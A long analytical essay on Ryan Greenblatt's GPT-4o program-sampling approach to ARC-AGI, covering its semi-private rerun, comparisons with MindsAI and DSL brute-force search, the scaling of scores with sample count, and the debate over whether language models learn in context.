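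The rerun differed from the published experiment. Greenblatt had said he would submit a version with fewer samples, and ARC Prize's descriptions of what it ran do not quite agree. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) attributes the 43% to 2,048 programs per task, checked against the demonstrations, and does not mention revision. But when ARC Prize introduced the leaderboard, it wrote that the method generated and refined programs, and its current listing, *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, says the method refines "thousands of candidate programs per task". For the same entry, LeGris and colleagues give the published method's figure of about 8,000 samples, with corrections.

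The rerun probably included revision. Without revision, Greenblatt had scored 34% on his sample with 2,048 first attempts from his best prompt and three guesses, well short of the rerun's 42% with two guesses. The rerun could plausibly have used 2,048 samples in total if it used the later version of his method, which scored 36% with about 256 samples and two guesses. If that version also gained three points with each doubling of samples, it would reach about 45% with 2,048. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to the rerun's score than an estimate for 8,000 samples would be.

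The current listing also gives a cost of $40,000, which is unlikely to be the price of the rerun. It matches what Greenblatt said he had spent on OpenAI's service over the whole project, including a good deal of inefficient experimenting, and it is four times what the leaderboard allowed for an entry.

The rerun used all 400 public tasks, fewer samples and two guesses, and any of these could have contributed to its score being lower than the original 50%. These differences don't affect the test for leaks, which only requires running the same system on both sets. Greenblatt had warned that using a sample of 100 tasks might make his results slightly too optimistic. The 42% and 43% are better figures for comparisons with other systems.

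They also allow a fair comparison with people, which was missing in June 2024. LeGris and colleagues compared people with Greenblatt's entry on the public evaluation set. With two guesses, the average online worker solved 60.2% of the tasks and GPT-4o's programs solved 42.0%. With one guess, the figures were 47.8% and 38.5%. People gained much more from the second guess, which they made knowing that the first was wrong, whereas the method chooses all its guesses in advance. Of the 168 tasks that the programs solved, all but two were also solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them. People solved another 225 that the programs did not.

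### The comparison with MindsAI

Greenblatt's method ranked first on the new leaderboard. But ARC Prize did not publish a semi-private score for MindsAI, so the two systems were never compared on tasks hidden from both. Meanwhile, MindsAI improved its score on the private set. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1*, published eleven days after the competition opened, reports a new record of 39% for the team and notes, for readers who had heard of scores above 50% with GPT-4o, that only private-set scores are official. By the time Mitchell wrote, MindsAI had reached 43%, the same score Greenblatt's method got on the semi-private set. Cole and Osman's *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that MindsAI's final version reached 58%.

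By ARC Prize's definition, Greenblatt never held the record. The evidence does not show whether his method was better than MindsAI's at the time. Icecuber had solved about 21% of the private tasks in 2020, according to Mitchell, and 17% of the semi-private ones, so the two hidden sets may be about equally hard, at least for that kind of search. If they are, Greenblatt's 43% in late June would put his method slightly ahead of MindsAI's 39%, but by less than the sampling error.

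The two systems would have had different exposure to ARC-like puzzles even if they had been tested on the same hidden tasks. MindsAI's model was trained on artificial puzzles beforehand, and it trains again on each test task. The system sets aside one demonstration pair to make a small puzzle with a known answer, then creates many variants by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids, and reordering the demonstrations. The model trains briefly on these before answering the real test input, writing the output grid directly. GPT-4o had only the handwritten examples in Greenblatt's prompt and whatever it had picked up from the internet.

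### Familiarity with the puzzles in general

The semi-private test can show whether a model benefits from having seen particular tasks, but not whether it benefits from having seen many similar ones, because that would help equally on published and unpublished tasks. A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised a version of this worry. He suggested that GPT-4o had absorbed assumptions about the puzzles from solvers that people had uploaded to GitHub, and he expected these assumptions to fail on hidden tasks. The 43% score on the semi-private test is evidence against that prediction, but GPT-4o may still have absorbed assumptions that also hold for the hidden tasks.

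There is now direct evidence of this kind of familiarity in later models. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt presented the grids as arrays of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Gemini 3 still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours the puzzles use for those digits. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. They argue that a reasoning model can overfit to a benchmark without seeing its hidden tasks, if it has trained on many public tasks and the hidden ones are similar enough. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose, but they cannot measure how much it helps.

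This complicates ARC Prize's remedy for its uneven evaluation sets. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers of the successor benchmark tested its evaluation sets on people and matched them for difficulty, so that a score on one would reliably predict a score on another. Such matching would have prevented the mistake about the 34%. But the more similar the rules in the hidden and public sets are, the less the hidden set protects against a model trained on the public one.

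Prior knowledge of the format alone probably helped GPT-4o little in Greenblatt's experiment, since his prompts already explained the format through worked examples. Knowing what sorts of rules the puzzles tend to use could have helped more, because it would make a correct program more likely to appear among a few thousand. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set under direct prompting, so any such knowledge helped little without the rest of the method, but that score does not show how much the knowledge contributed when combined with the method.

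## Whether sampling thousands of programs is brute force

A reader of Redwood Research's blog called Greenblatt's method "fancier brute forcing". Greenblatt replied that it was "very, very far off actual brute force". They were partly arguing about the term, which people who work on ARC-AGI use for searches that start with very different amounts of knowledge.

*ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a research review, describes a blind search that should work in principle: list every possible Python program from the shortest up, run each on the demonstration pairs, and keep the first that reproduces them all. In practice this fails. Python source code uses about 95 ordinary characters, which make 95 × 95 = 9,025 two-character strings, so a search limited to Greenblatt's 8,160 programs would stop before it had tried every string of two characters.

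The searches that did well in the 2020 competition also tried combinations systematically, but they combined grid operations that people had written for these puzzles. One widely used DSL, by Michael Hodel, has 160 such operations. Ignoring the settings each operation takes, there are about four million ways to chain three of them, few enough for a computer to try them all, and most of the results at least do something to a grid. ARC Prize usually means this kind of search when it refers to brute force.

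GPT-4o reads the task's demonstration pairs before writing programs, so the programs depend on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists Greenblatt's method under program generation by language models and lists brute-force search over a DSL separately. A few months earlier, however, ARC Prize had used his results in an argument that gave much less weight to the difference between the two approaches.

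### ARC Prize's argument

In September 2024, ARC Prize said that ever more test-time compute (computing used while solving a task) would not lead to artificial general intelligence, and it gave Greenblatt's method as one of its examples.

ARC Prize argues that a system can raise its score through trial and error without becoming more intelligent. Greenblatt's score rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, and ARC Prize says that any brute-force search produces a similar curve. It also says that brute force with "zero AI" can solve at least half of ARC-AGI, and that people "see" a handful of possible solutions and check them rather than generating thousands. It adds that beating the benchmark by trial and error would take over 100 million programs per task.

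Knoop and Chollet (2024) repeated the argument the following month in a joint talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. In his half, Chollet then recommended something close to what Greenblatt had done. He explained that the number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer, so a search needs a trained model's fast, approximate judgement to guide it. He compared this to chess, where a player calculates only the few moves that intuition suggests.

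So Chollet accepted that a language model can guide a search. ARC Prize's argument was about whether more search is enough for general intelligence, and it could be right even if GPT-4o had contributed a great deal. Criticism of Greenblatt's result also depended on the claim that GPT-4o had contributed little.

### Why each doubling adds about three points

With Greenblatt's best prompt, V2, and no revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points.

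Suppose that every sample for a given task has the same chance *p* of being a correct program, independently of the others. The chance that *k* samples all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this formula to work out how an average score grows with repeated sampling. For a single task, the formula gives the following chances of success.

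| Chance *p* per sample | 128 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 9.7% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.9% |

For any single task, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over four or five doublings of the number of samples, and hardly changes before or after that.

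The straight line appears when tasks of very different difficulty are averaged. Suppose that *p* is between 1/1,000 and 1/2,000 for 3% of the tasks, between 1/2,000 and 1/4,000 for another 3%, and so on. Each doubling then brings roughly the next 3% within reach. In general, if *f*(*p*) describes how the tasks are spread over values of *p*, the average score is

1 − ∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*.

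When *f*(*p*) = *c*/*p* over a wide range, each doubling of *k* within that range adds *c* × ln 2 to the score. A gain of three points per doubling means *c* ≈ 0.043.

This pattern must end eventually, because 3% of tasks for every halving of *p* would account for all the tasks after about 33 halvings. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the distribution of *p* near zero instead follows *p*^(*b* − 1) for some positive *b*, the negative logarithm of the average score shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*b*), so the score approaches 100% ever more slowly. When *b* is small, the curve can look almost straight over a limited range. Greenblatt also tried a curve that approaches but never exceeds 100%, but it fitted his data slightly worse than the straight line.

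### The extrapolation to 100 million programs

ARC Prize's figure of 100 million can be reproduced from Greenblatt's numbers. If first attempts solve a share *u* of the tasks and revision goes on solving about a fifth of the rest, the final score is

*u* + 0.2(1 − *u*) = 0.2 + 0.8*u*.

A final score of 85% therefore requires *u* = 81.25%. Greenblatt expected 37% from 4,096 samples with V2, which leaves 44.25 points to gain. At three points per doubling, that takes 14.75 doublings, or about 113 million samples (4,096 × 2^14.75).

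In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million samples, though he called the assumption about revision "dubious". Chollet and colleagues estimate that a method like his would need approximately 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. They presumably extended the same curve, so the agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

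The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope. At 2.5 points per doubling instead of three, it is about 870 million programs, and at 3.5 it is about 26 million. It also assumes that the trend holds for almost fifteen doublings, which is longer than Greenblatt expected. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the estimate is good enough to show that nobody would reach 85% with GPT-4o just by drawing more samples.

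Even 113 million programs would be a tiny number for a blind search. A search that listed Python programs from the shortest up would only have reached strings of five characters by then.

### Shape and height

ARC Prize is right that brute force can produce this kind of curve. If a language offers *x* choices at each step, it contains about *x*^*n* programs of length *n*, so making the programs one step longer multiplies the work by *x*. If the solutions to the tasks are spread evenly over program lengths, each added step solves about the same number of new tasks, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs tried.

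GPT-4o's samples produce a straight line for a similar reason. Its chances of success vary enormously from task to task. The line's shape reflects this wide spread in difficulty, which can occur with both kinds of search, so it cannot show which kind produced it.

The height of the curve is more informative than its slope, because two searches can have the same slope even when one of them is close to useless. If GPT-4o's chance of success on every task were 1,000 times smaller, the slope would be the same, but reaching any given score would take ten more doublings of the number of samples. At three points per doubling, the score for any given number of samples would be 30 points lower, so V2 would have scored about 4% with 2,048 samples instead of 34%.

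A few experiments have compared guided and unguided search directly. *HYSYNTH* describes one task in detail, in which grey objects take the colour of a single-cell neighbour. An unguided search of the paper's DSL went through about 450,000 programs before finding a solution, while GPT-4o, writing in the same DSL, produced a correct program within 125 samples. The ratio is in the thousands, but it is very rough because it comes from a single success on a single task.

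*NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) reports a larger test on 100 ARC tasks with Hodel's DSL. Each search had a limit of a million programs or five minutes per task. An unguided search that tried the shortest programs first solved four tasks. For the guided search, a language model (a recent one from DeepSeek, not GPT-4o) first proposed a few programs for each task. The search then preferred operations that the proposals used in similar positions, and it solved 40 tasks. The proposals alone had solved 13, or 15 counting programs that broke the rules of the DSL.

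Neither the model nor the search would have got far alone in this test. With the same language and budget, the search solved ten times as many tasks when it used information from the model. That information can be useful even when every program it comes from is wrong. In *HYSYNTH*'s tests on 70 text-editing problems, GPT-4o's own programs solved none, but a search guided by them solved five times as many problems as an unguided one.

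### How near the model has to be

Greenblatt's main reply to the charge of brute force was that drawing 6,000 random Python programs would not work. GPT-4o's programs must already be concentrated near the right one for so few to be enough.

For an even chance of success within 8,000 tries, (1 − *p*)^8,000 must equal one half, so each try needs a chance *p* of about 1 in 11,500. This is a kind of average, because revisions have different chances from first attempts. Random code would succeed far less often. A correct program for the invented task with the red and grey cells takes about 70 words and symbols of Python. Even if a random generator had only two options at each position, it would produce that exact program about once in 10^21 tries. Many other programs are also correct, which raises the chance, but Python usually offers far more than two options, which lowers it. On the two-option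 assumption, 8,000 tries are enough to cover 13 or 14 of the 70 choices by chance, and the model has to get the others right.

A reader of the blog raised the infinite monkey theorem, which says that random typing eventually produces any given text. The reader pointed out that a random generator would eventually solve the puzzles too, though nobody would call it intelligent, and suggested a measure that takes the number of trials into account. This is a good objection to counting eventual success as evidence, but by that measure GPT-4o does far better than random typing, which would need vastly more than 8,000 attempts.

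The search space is large when measured by the number of possible answer grids, since a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways. Another reader had wondered whether it might be small because the answer is only a grid of whole numbers.

Still, random Python is too easy a comparison. GPT-4o could beat it by an enormous factor using only general knowledge of grid-manipulating programs, without understanding the task. A harder test would use programs that GPT-4o had written for other tasks. If 8,000 of those solved a task as often as 8,000 programs written for that task, the model would be contributing only this general knowledge. Greenblatt's post reports no such test.

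Other evidence suggests that the guidance is specific to the task. In the *HYSYNTH* example, nearly all of GPT-4o's programs used the three relevant operations, which recolour an object, look up a colour and find a neighbour. None used irrelevant ones such as moving or rotating. GPT-4o also solved 9% of the public evaluation set under direct prompting, where knowing how to write plausible Python is little help. Greenblatt is therefore right that the search was far from blind, but no one has measured how much of the guidance came from understanding the particular rule.

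### Fewer samples, and how people do it

One sceptic on the blog thought that needing 5,000 programs was "more luck" than reasoning, but granted that GPT-4o must have some idea of the solution. The sceptic said they would be persuaded by success with fewer than 500 programs and a score on hidden tasks that was competitive with people's.

Greenblatt replied that 128 samples were enough to score 26% on the public evaluation set and 47% on his held-out training tasks. He did not say in the reply whether the 26% included revisions; the straight line for V2 would give about 21% at 128 samples. He later added that an updated version of the method scored 36% with about 256 samples. For an even chance of success within 128 tries, *p*, the chance that a single program is correct, only has to be about 1 in 185.

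This met the sceptic's first condition but not the second, since typical people do much better than 36%. Greenblatt asked whether the new figures had changed anything. The sceptic answered that they had, "to a non-significant degree", and asked for a system that improves its programs using feedback on how close they are to correct. Greenblatt's method already included one round of such revision.

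The full method used 8,160 samples to reach 50%, but less than 2% of those samples were enough to reach more than half of that score. The remaining samples went mostly towards harder tasks, for which GPT-4o rarely wrote a correct program. "Brute force" therefore describes the attempt on those tasks better than it describes the method as a whole.

ARC Prize's remark that people test only a handful of ideas is plausible, but ARC Prize gives no measurement to support it. People can report only the ideas they are aware of. Greenblatt accepted that people consciously consider fewer candidates, but called this a difference of degree, not of kind.

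A study of people's mistakes gives his view some support. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) looked for programs that reproduce individual answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks, including wrong ones. For a large share of the wrong answers, the researchers found a matching program that was, on average, 2.84 line edits from a correct one. People often seem to arrive at a nearly correct rule, much as GPT-4o wrote nearly correct programs. But the method limited the number of edits, which accounts for some of this closeness. It also typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid, so it cannot establish which rule a person had in mind, let alone how many they had considered.

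If people do test far fewer ideas, GPT-4o was much less efficient than they are. That would count against GPT-4o on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which includes efficiency, but it would not mean the search was blind.

### What brute force had already solved

The claim that half of ARC-AGI can be solved with "zero AI" comes from the 2020 competition. Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the private evaluation tasks were solved by at least one team, and that all of these teams used some form of brute-force program search. The best single entry scored only about 20%.

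The 49% counts a task as solved if any of the teams got it right, so it is not the score of any system, and adding teams gives each task more chances to be counted. A system that combined the teams' programs would have to choose two or three answers per task from everything they proposed, without knowing which were right. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless describe combining the programs as a strategy that "could achieve 49%".

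A better figure for this purpose is 40%, the highest score they report for a single brute-force submission on the private set. This is close to the 43% that Greenblatt's method scored on the semi-private set. They conclude that program search guided by deep learning did not yet "decisively beat" brute-force search over a DSL when the two had comparable computing budgets.

That comparison leaves out the work of the person who designed the DSL. *ARC-AGI 2025* explains that an author may solve all the training tasks by hand and then write the operations that the solutions need. A person has therefore worked out what kinds of things happen in these puzzles before the search starts. GPT-4o, by contrast, had to write its programs in ordinary Python. A good DSL is also not enough on its own, since unguided search with Hodel's language solved only four tasks out of 100. Successful entries such as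 icecuber also depend on well-chosen operations and very efficient code. It is fair to say that they contain no AI, but people used their intelligence to direct the search.

The 2020 results are better evidence about the benchmark than about GPT-4o. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 is so easy to solve by brute force that it is not a useful sign of progress. This weakens Greenblatt's 50% as evidence of general reasoning, because some of the tasks evidently do not require it. It also weakens the case against language models, because a model's failure on a puzzle is poor evidence that it cannot reason if a search with no understanding can solve the same puzzle.

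None of this shows how GPT-4o solved the tasks it did. Comparing the results task by task would be more useful. If GPT-4o mostly solved the same tasks as the DSL searches, that would strengthen the suspicion that these are the easy ones. If it solved many that they missed, the 49% would matter much less.

### Programs that fit the demonstrations and fail the test

ARC Prize wrote that accuracy will keep rising as long as the search has an outside check that contains the answer. The demonstration pairs are an imperfect check, because a wrong program can reproduce all of them.

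Programs that fit the demonstrations but fail on the test inputs are a common problem. *MADIL* (2025) describes a solver that prefers programs giving a compact description of the grids. On 21 training tasks, it found a program that fitted the demonstrations but got some or all of the test inputs wrong. It found no fitting program for another 62 tasks that it seemed able to solve. More search might help with those 62, but it would not by itself fix the 21.

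In the searches that Pourcel and colleagues ran, the gap between producing a correct grid and choosing it in the vote averaged 9.5 points.

The formula for repeated sampling does not account for this gap. It gives the chance that a correct program turns up, which approaches 100% with enough samples for every task on which *p* is above zero. But as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the three outputs that demonstration-fitting programs produce most often. If the correct grid is not among them, further sampling will not help. Greenblatt's method might therefore never reach 85%, even with hundreds of millions of programs.

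A trained model can also help choose among the programs that fit the demonstrations. A blind search needs some other rule, usually to take the shortest program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet did not expect the simplest fitting program to generalise well, and he suggested that a solver could learn from past solutions which programs are likely. Sampling from GPT-4o has a similar effect without an extra mechanism, because the more probable a program is under the model, the more often it appears among the samples and the more votes its output gets.

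Greenblatt noted that some tasks have a detail that is hard to work out but has only a few sensible values, such as which of two colours to use. With three guesses, a system can get such a task right by luck, without understanding that detail. He warned that the gap between his method and people might therefore be larger than the scores suggest.

### The same search with different models

If the results came mostly from the search, replacing the model should change them little. Pourcel and colleagues gave 6,000 attempts per task to several models, including three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family trained for programming. They also repeated the search after training each model on programs from earlier searches.

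| Model size | One program | 6,000 first attempts | 3,000 first attempts and 3,000 revisions | The same search after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| 14 | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| 32 | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% | 44.38% |

With revision, the largest model scored 11 points higher than the smallest. Without revision, increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters more than doubled the score, but a further increase to 32 billion made almost no difference. The number of attempts was the same throughout, so the gains must come from better programs.

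In the column for single programs, the two smaller models both scored 1%, but with 6,000 attempts one solved more than twice as many tasks as the other. A single-attempt score is the average over all tasks of *p*, the chance that one attempt solves the task, and a few easy tasks can dominate it. The score with 6,000 attempts depends on how many tasks have a *p* of at least about one in several thousand. Differences between models at such low values of *p* barely change the single-attempt score. This supports part of the capability reading, since a test with a single answer can miss real differences in what models can produce.

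Training had the largest effect. It raised the smallest model's score from 14.25% to 36.25% with no increase in the number of attempts per task in the final search. Some of that gain came from further training on the evaluation tasks, without their answers, but the model had already reached 33% after learning only from programs written for the training tasks. Training more than doubled the score by guiding the search better, while the untrained version had stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts.

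Pourcel and colleagues did not run these searches with GPT-4o, so the table does not show how much of Greenblatt's score depended on that model. They also used different prompts, so their best untrained model's 26.25% cannot be compared directly with his 42%. The results do show that some reasonable code-writing models do not reach a high score even with several thousand attempts. They also suggest that stronger models need far fewer attempts. A single program from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model Google released in 2025, solved 38.25% of the tasks, about as many as GPT-4o's 5,120 first attempts solved in Greenblatt's sample.

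### Very small networks

Two systems from 2025 solve many of the puzzles without a language model or a search through written programs. In their report on that year's competition, Chollet and colleagues list reported ARC-AGI-1 scores of 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has seven million weights, and 20% for CompressARC, which has 76,000. The smallest model in the table above has about a thousand times as many weights as TRM.

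CompressARC starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a compact description has to capture the rule. It adjusts its weights in small steps, without ever branching into alternative candidates the way a program search does.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify its score. It solved 40% of the public evaluation set when it answered 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and took a vote, and 29.25% when it answered once. The network also receives an identifying label for each puzzle as part of its input. When the researchers replaced the labels with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero.

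*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why the label matters so much in models of this type. The network is trained on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it will be tested on, but not on the test inputs. When it answers, it no longer receives those pairs, and its only link to them is what it learned about the puzzle's label. The network therefore has to be trained on a new puzzle before it can attempt that puzzle.

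Both systems count against treating a score of 20 to 45% on ARC-AGI-1 as proof of general reasoning. A network with 76,000 weights and no knowledge of anything outside one puzzle has very little general ability. But neither system searches blindly, because each adjusts its weights to fit the puzzle's demonstrations. GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed in Greenblatt's experiment, so it could use the demonstrations only through its prompt.

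## Whether the model learns while it works on a puzzle

Greenblatt took his result as evidence that GPT-4o learns something from each puzzle's examples. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* he set out three claims and argued that, given his score, at least one of them must be false:

1. A modest score on ARC-AGI, such as 50% on the public evaluation set, requires at least a little learning on each task at runtime, meaning while the system is solving it.
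2. Choosing among a moderate number of programs, such as 6,000, does not count as learning in the usual sense.
3. Current language models never learn at runtime.

Greenblatt's method got such a score, so if the score requires learning, some part of the method learned. He had written the prompts before running the test tasks, so any learning on those tasks happened in GPT-4o or in the code that picked among its programs. If picking programs is not learning, then GPT-4o must have learned, and the third claim is false.

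Greenblatt accepts that conclusion. He says the model learns much less competently than a person, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples. He also grants that the argument would fail if leaked answers explained much of the score, but the later test on unpublished tasks makes that unlikely.

He was arguing against Chollet, who had told Patel that a prompted model "is not actually learning anything on the fly". Anyone who keeps that view has to give up one of the other two claims.

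### Scores without learning

A decent score does not always require learning. A table of answers to the 400 public tasks would score 100% on them without any learning. Chollet made the same point about skill in general in his talk with Knoop: "You just need a big lookup table" (Knoop and Chollet). He also thought a developer could generate hundreds of millions of artificial puzzles, train a model on them and rely on the overlap with the test. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," he said in the interview.

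The claim is more plausible if limited to systems without such shortcuts. A table of public answers would have scored zero on the semi-private set, where Greenblatt's method scored 43%. Training on many similar puzzles also achieves less than one might expect. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with eight billion weights, trained on artificial ARC-like tasks, solved 18.3% of the public evaluation set when its weights were fixed after training.

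Chollet and colleagues report that no system that outputs the grid directly with fixed weights scored above 11%. They presumably mean on the private set, since their report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public one. They conclude that solving ARC-AGI requires adapting to each task at test time. So Chollet accepts, as Greenblatt had guessed, that a good score requires learning.

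Brute-force search is a harder case. A search over hand-written grid operations scored 40% on the private set without any model. If searching is not learning, then a decent score is possible without learning, which contradicts the premise of Greenblatt's argument. If searching is learning, then choosing among programs may be learning too, and a sceptic can credit the learning to that step. Under either view, the sceptic need not accept that GPT-4o itself learns.

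Greenblatt had thought of the first possibility and replied that it applies much less to his method. That seems fair, because his method tried thousands of programs, not millions, and had no operations built for the puzzles. But his argument now depends on the selection having contributed little.

### Whether choosing a program is learning

Greenblatt wrote that Chollet might disagree with him about selection, but that this would be unreasonable. Chollet had in effect already disagreed in the interview, where he said that every way of building models has a "learning engine". In deep learning it is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. In program search it is the search itself, which tries programs until one fits the examples. In this sense, a system that writes thousands of programs and keeps the ones that fit has learned, whether or not the model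 inside it has.

In statistics, picking the hypothesis from a fixed list that best fits the data is a standard example of learning. The demonstration pairs also gave the system information that GPT-4o lacked, because GPT-4o could not identify which of its programs were right.

However, selecting one of 6,000 programs adds at most about 13 bits of information (log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6), each equivalent to one yes-or-no choice. Even an easy task needs a program with dozens of such choices.

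A sceptic can therefore avoid the contradiction by counting selection as learning, but then has to explain how GPT-4o got within thirteen yes-or-no answers of solving an unfamiliar puzzle. Chollet attributes this to memory.

### The model as a store of programs

In the October 2024 talk, Chollet described a language model as a database of "skill programs", each of which maps a set of situations to suitable responses. The prompt works like a query that retrieves one or more programs, which the model then applies to the input. With unlimited memory, a model would store these programs as a plain lookup table. Because its weights are limited, training forces it to compress them by building new programs out of pieces of old ones, and this makes it generalise a little. He hypothesised that "LLM performance depends purely on task familiarity".

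In the interview, Patel offered a counterexample from Google's report that Gemini 1.5 could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet replied that the model had probably reused a template from its enormous training data.

This reply would fit almost any success, because nobody can list the templates a model holds, so nobody can show that a particular one was missing. Chollet also doesn't clearly separate retrieving a program from building one. He defines the harder kind of reasoning as making a new program from "bits and pieces of existing programs", and he says that models store reusable bits of programs. If GPT-4o holds small pieces such as "find the red cell" and "paint between two cells", and combines them to fit a new set of examples, it is doing at least some of what he says it cannot do.

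Chollet partly conceded this when he answered "I think so" to Patel's suggestion that models cover the earliest part of a spectrum of generalisation. A commenter under Greenblatt's post proposed a charitable reading, in which models can search only shallowly within a prompt and so depend heavily on what they have stored. On that reading, Chollet and Greenblatt mostly disagree about how much GPT-4o learns, and "never" is an overstatement.

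### The Caesar cipher

Chollet's claim that models could handle a Caesar cipher with a shift of three or five but not nine makes it easier to test whether they memorize common cases or carry out the procedure. If a model stores only the common cases, its accuracy should depend on how often a shift appears online. If it carries out the procedure but sometimes makes mistakes, its accuracy should also depend on how many steps the shift requires.

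*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used shift ciphers to study what makes tasks hard for language models. It notes that a shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) extended this work to models that write out their reasoning, and separated the effect of how common a shift is from the effect of how many steps it takes. It found evidence of memorisation and also what it calls "hallmarks of true reasoning".

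*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives examples from GPT-4o itself. Asked to decode a message with a shift of six, GPT-4o wrote out the change for each letter and got the right answer. It made mistakes when it encoded a message without writing out the steps, but undoing the shift turns its answer into "goon deeds bring joty", so most of the letters must have been right. With the very common shift of three, it decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, but the first should be "rakibo", and GPT-4o seems to have replaced it with a string that looks more like a word. These single outputs do not give a success rate, but one would not expect them from a model that can only handle common shifts.

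Newer models have solved much harder ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter written in code on Napoleon's orders. The letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years, so there was no published solution to memorise. A model that can decode it is very unlikely to fail on a simple shift cipher because the shift is nine, although the letter did not test this directly. Chollet's example no longer holds for current models, and it was already overstated for GPT-4o.

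A model that can decode a Caesar cipher with an unusual shift has stored something more general than a few cases. This doesn't settle the argument about learning, because it doesn't show that the model can arrive at a new procedure. A person who asks a model to decode a Caesar cipher names the procedure and often the shift, while in ARC-AGI the model has to find the rule from examples.

### Whether learning requires changing the weights

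Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a critic writing as JWS asked why people call in-context learning "learning" when the model's weights are frozen. A new session with GPT-4o starts with no more knowledge than the last one did. Even within a session, enough irrelevant text will push the original task out of the prompt, and the model loses whatever it had picked up. JWS wanted to keep the claim that models never learn at runtime, but was unsatisfied with rejecting either of the other two claims.

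Greenblatt replied that something is frozen in every kind of learning. Training changes a model's weights but not the computer chips that store them, and people still call that learning. In his view, a system can learn as long as some part of its state changes. When a model reads a prompt, the part that changes is its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes.

JWS was not convinced, and saw activations as just the output of matrix multiplication, not as something that takes on a new state. Greenblatt answered that anyone who says that only the activations learn should describe human short-term memory the same way. By that reasoning, when a person learns something for less than a minute, a passing state of the neurons would be doing the learning, not the brain. Another participant gave the example of six-digit confirmation codes, which people remember just long enough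 to type in.

Researchers mostly use the word "learning" as Greenblatt does. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops, an outer one in which training changes the weights and an inner one in which the model adapts its internal representations to the examples in a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up in-context learning as "Learning, not Training" and says it suffers from "long-term memory loss". *Nested Learning* (2025) uses an even broader definition, which covers any model that adapts to a given context, whatever its design.

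JWS is right that the model retains nothing from one puzzle to the next, but ARC-AGI does not require it to. Each task has its own rule, so a solver can forget one rule before starting on the next.

Agreeing on a definition of learning would not settle the empirical question of whether the changing activations only identify which stored rule fits the examples or produce a rule that the model did not have. The weights stay fixed in both cases, so neither JWS's definition nor Greenblatt's distinguishes the two.

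### Systems that do change their weights

Several of the best systems of 2024 used test-time training, in which the model's weights change for each task, so the dispute doesn't arise for them. Akyürek and colleagues make up to 250 practice puzzles from each task's own demonstrations, much as MindsAI does. The model trains on them briefly, changing only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which is created anew for each task. It then answers the real test input with all the demonstrations still in its prompt.

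This raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on the public evaluation set from 18.3% to 47.1%. In trials, a smaller model solved 24% fewer tasks with one shared adapter than with a separate adapter for each task. That suggests the model was learning something about the individual puzzles, not just getting more practice with the format.

Scores on hidden tasks were also high. Akyürek and colleagues' entry scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, compared with 43% for Greenblatt's. But it combined test-time training with another team's program-writing system, so its score does not measure test-time training alone. MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private set by the end of the 2024 competition. Cole and Osman report that test-time training roughly tripled their system's accuracy on that set, and they treat the training algorithm as part of the solver.

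These gains are good evidence that these models were weak at in-context learning. The demonstrations were already in the prompt, so if the models had been making full use of them, training on them would have added little.

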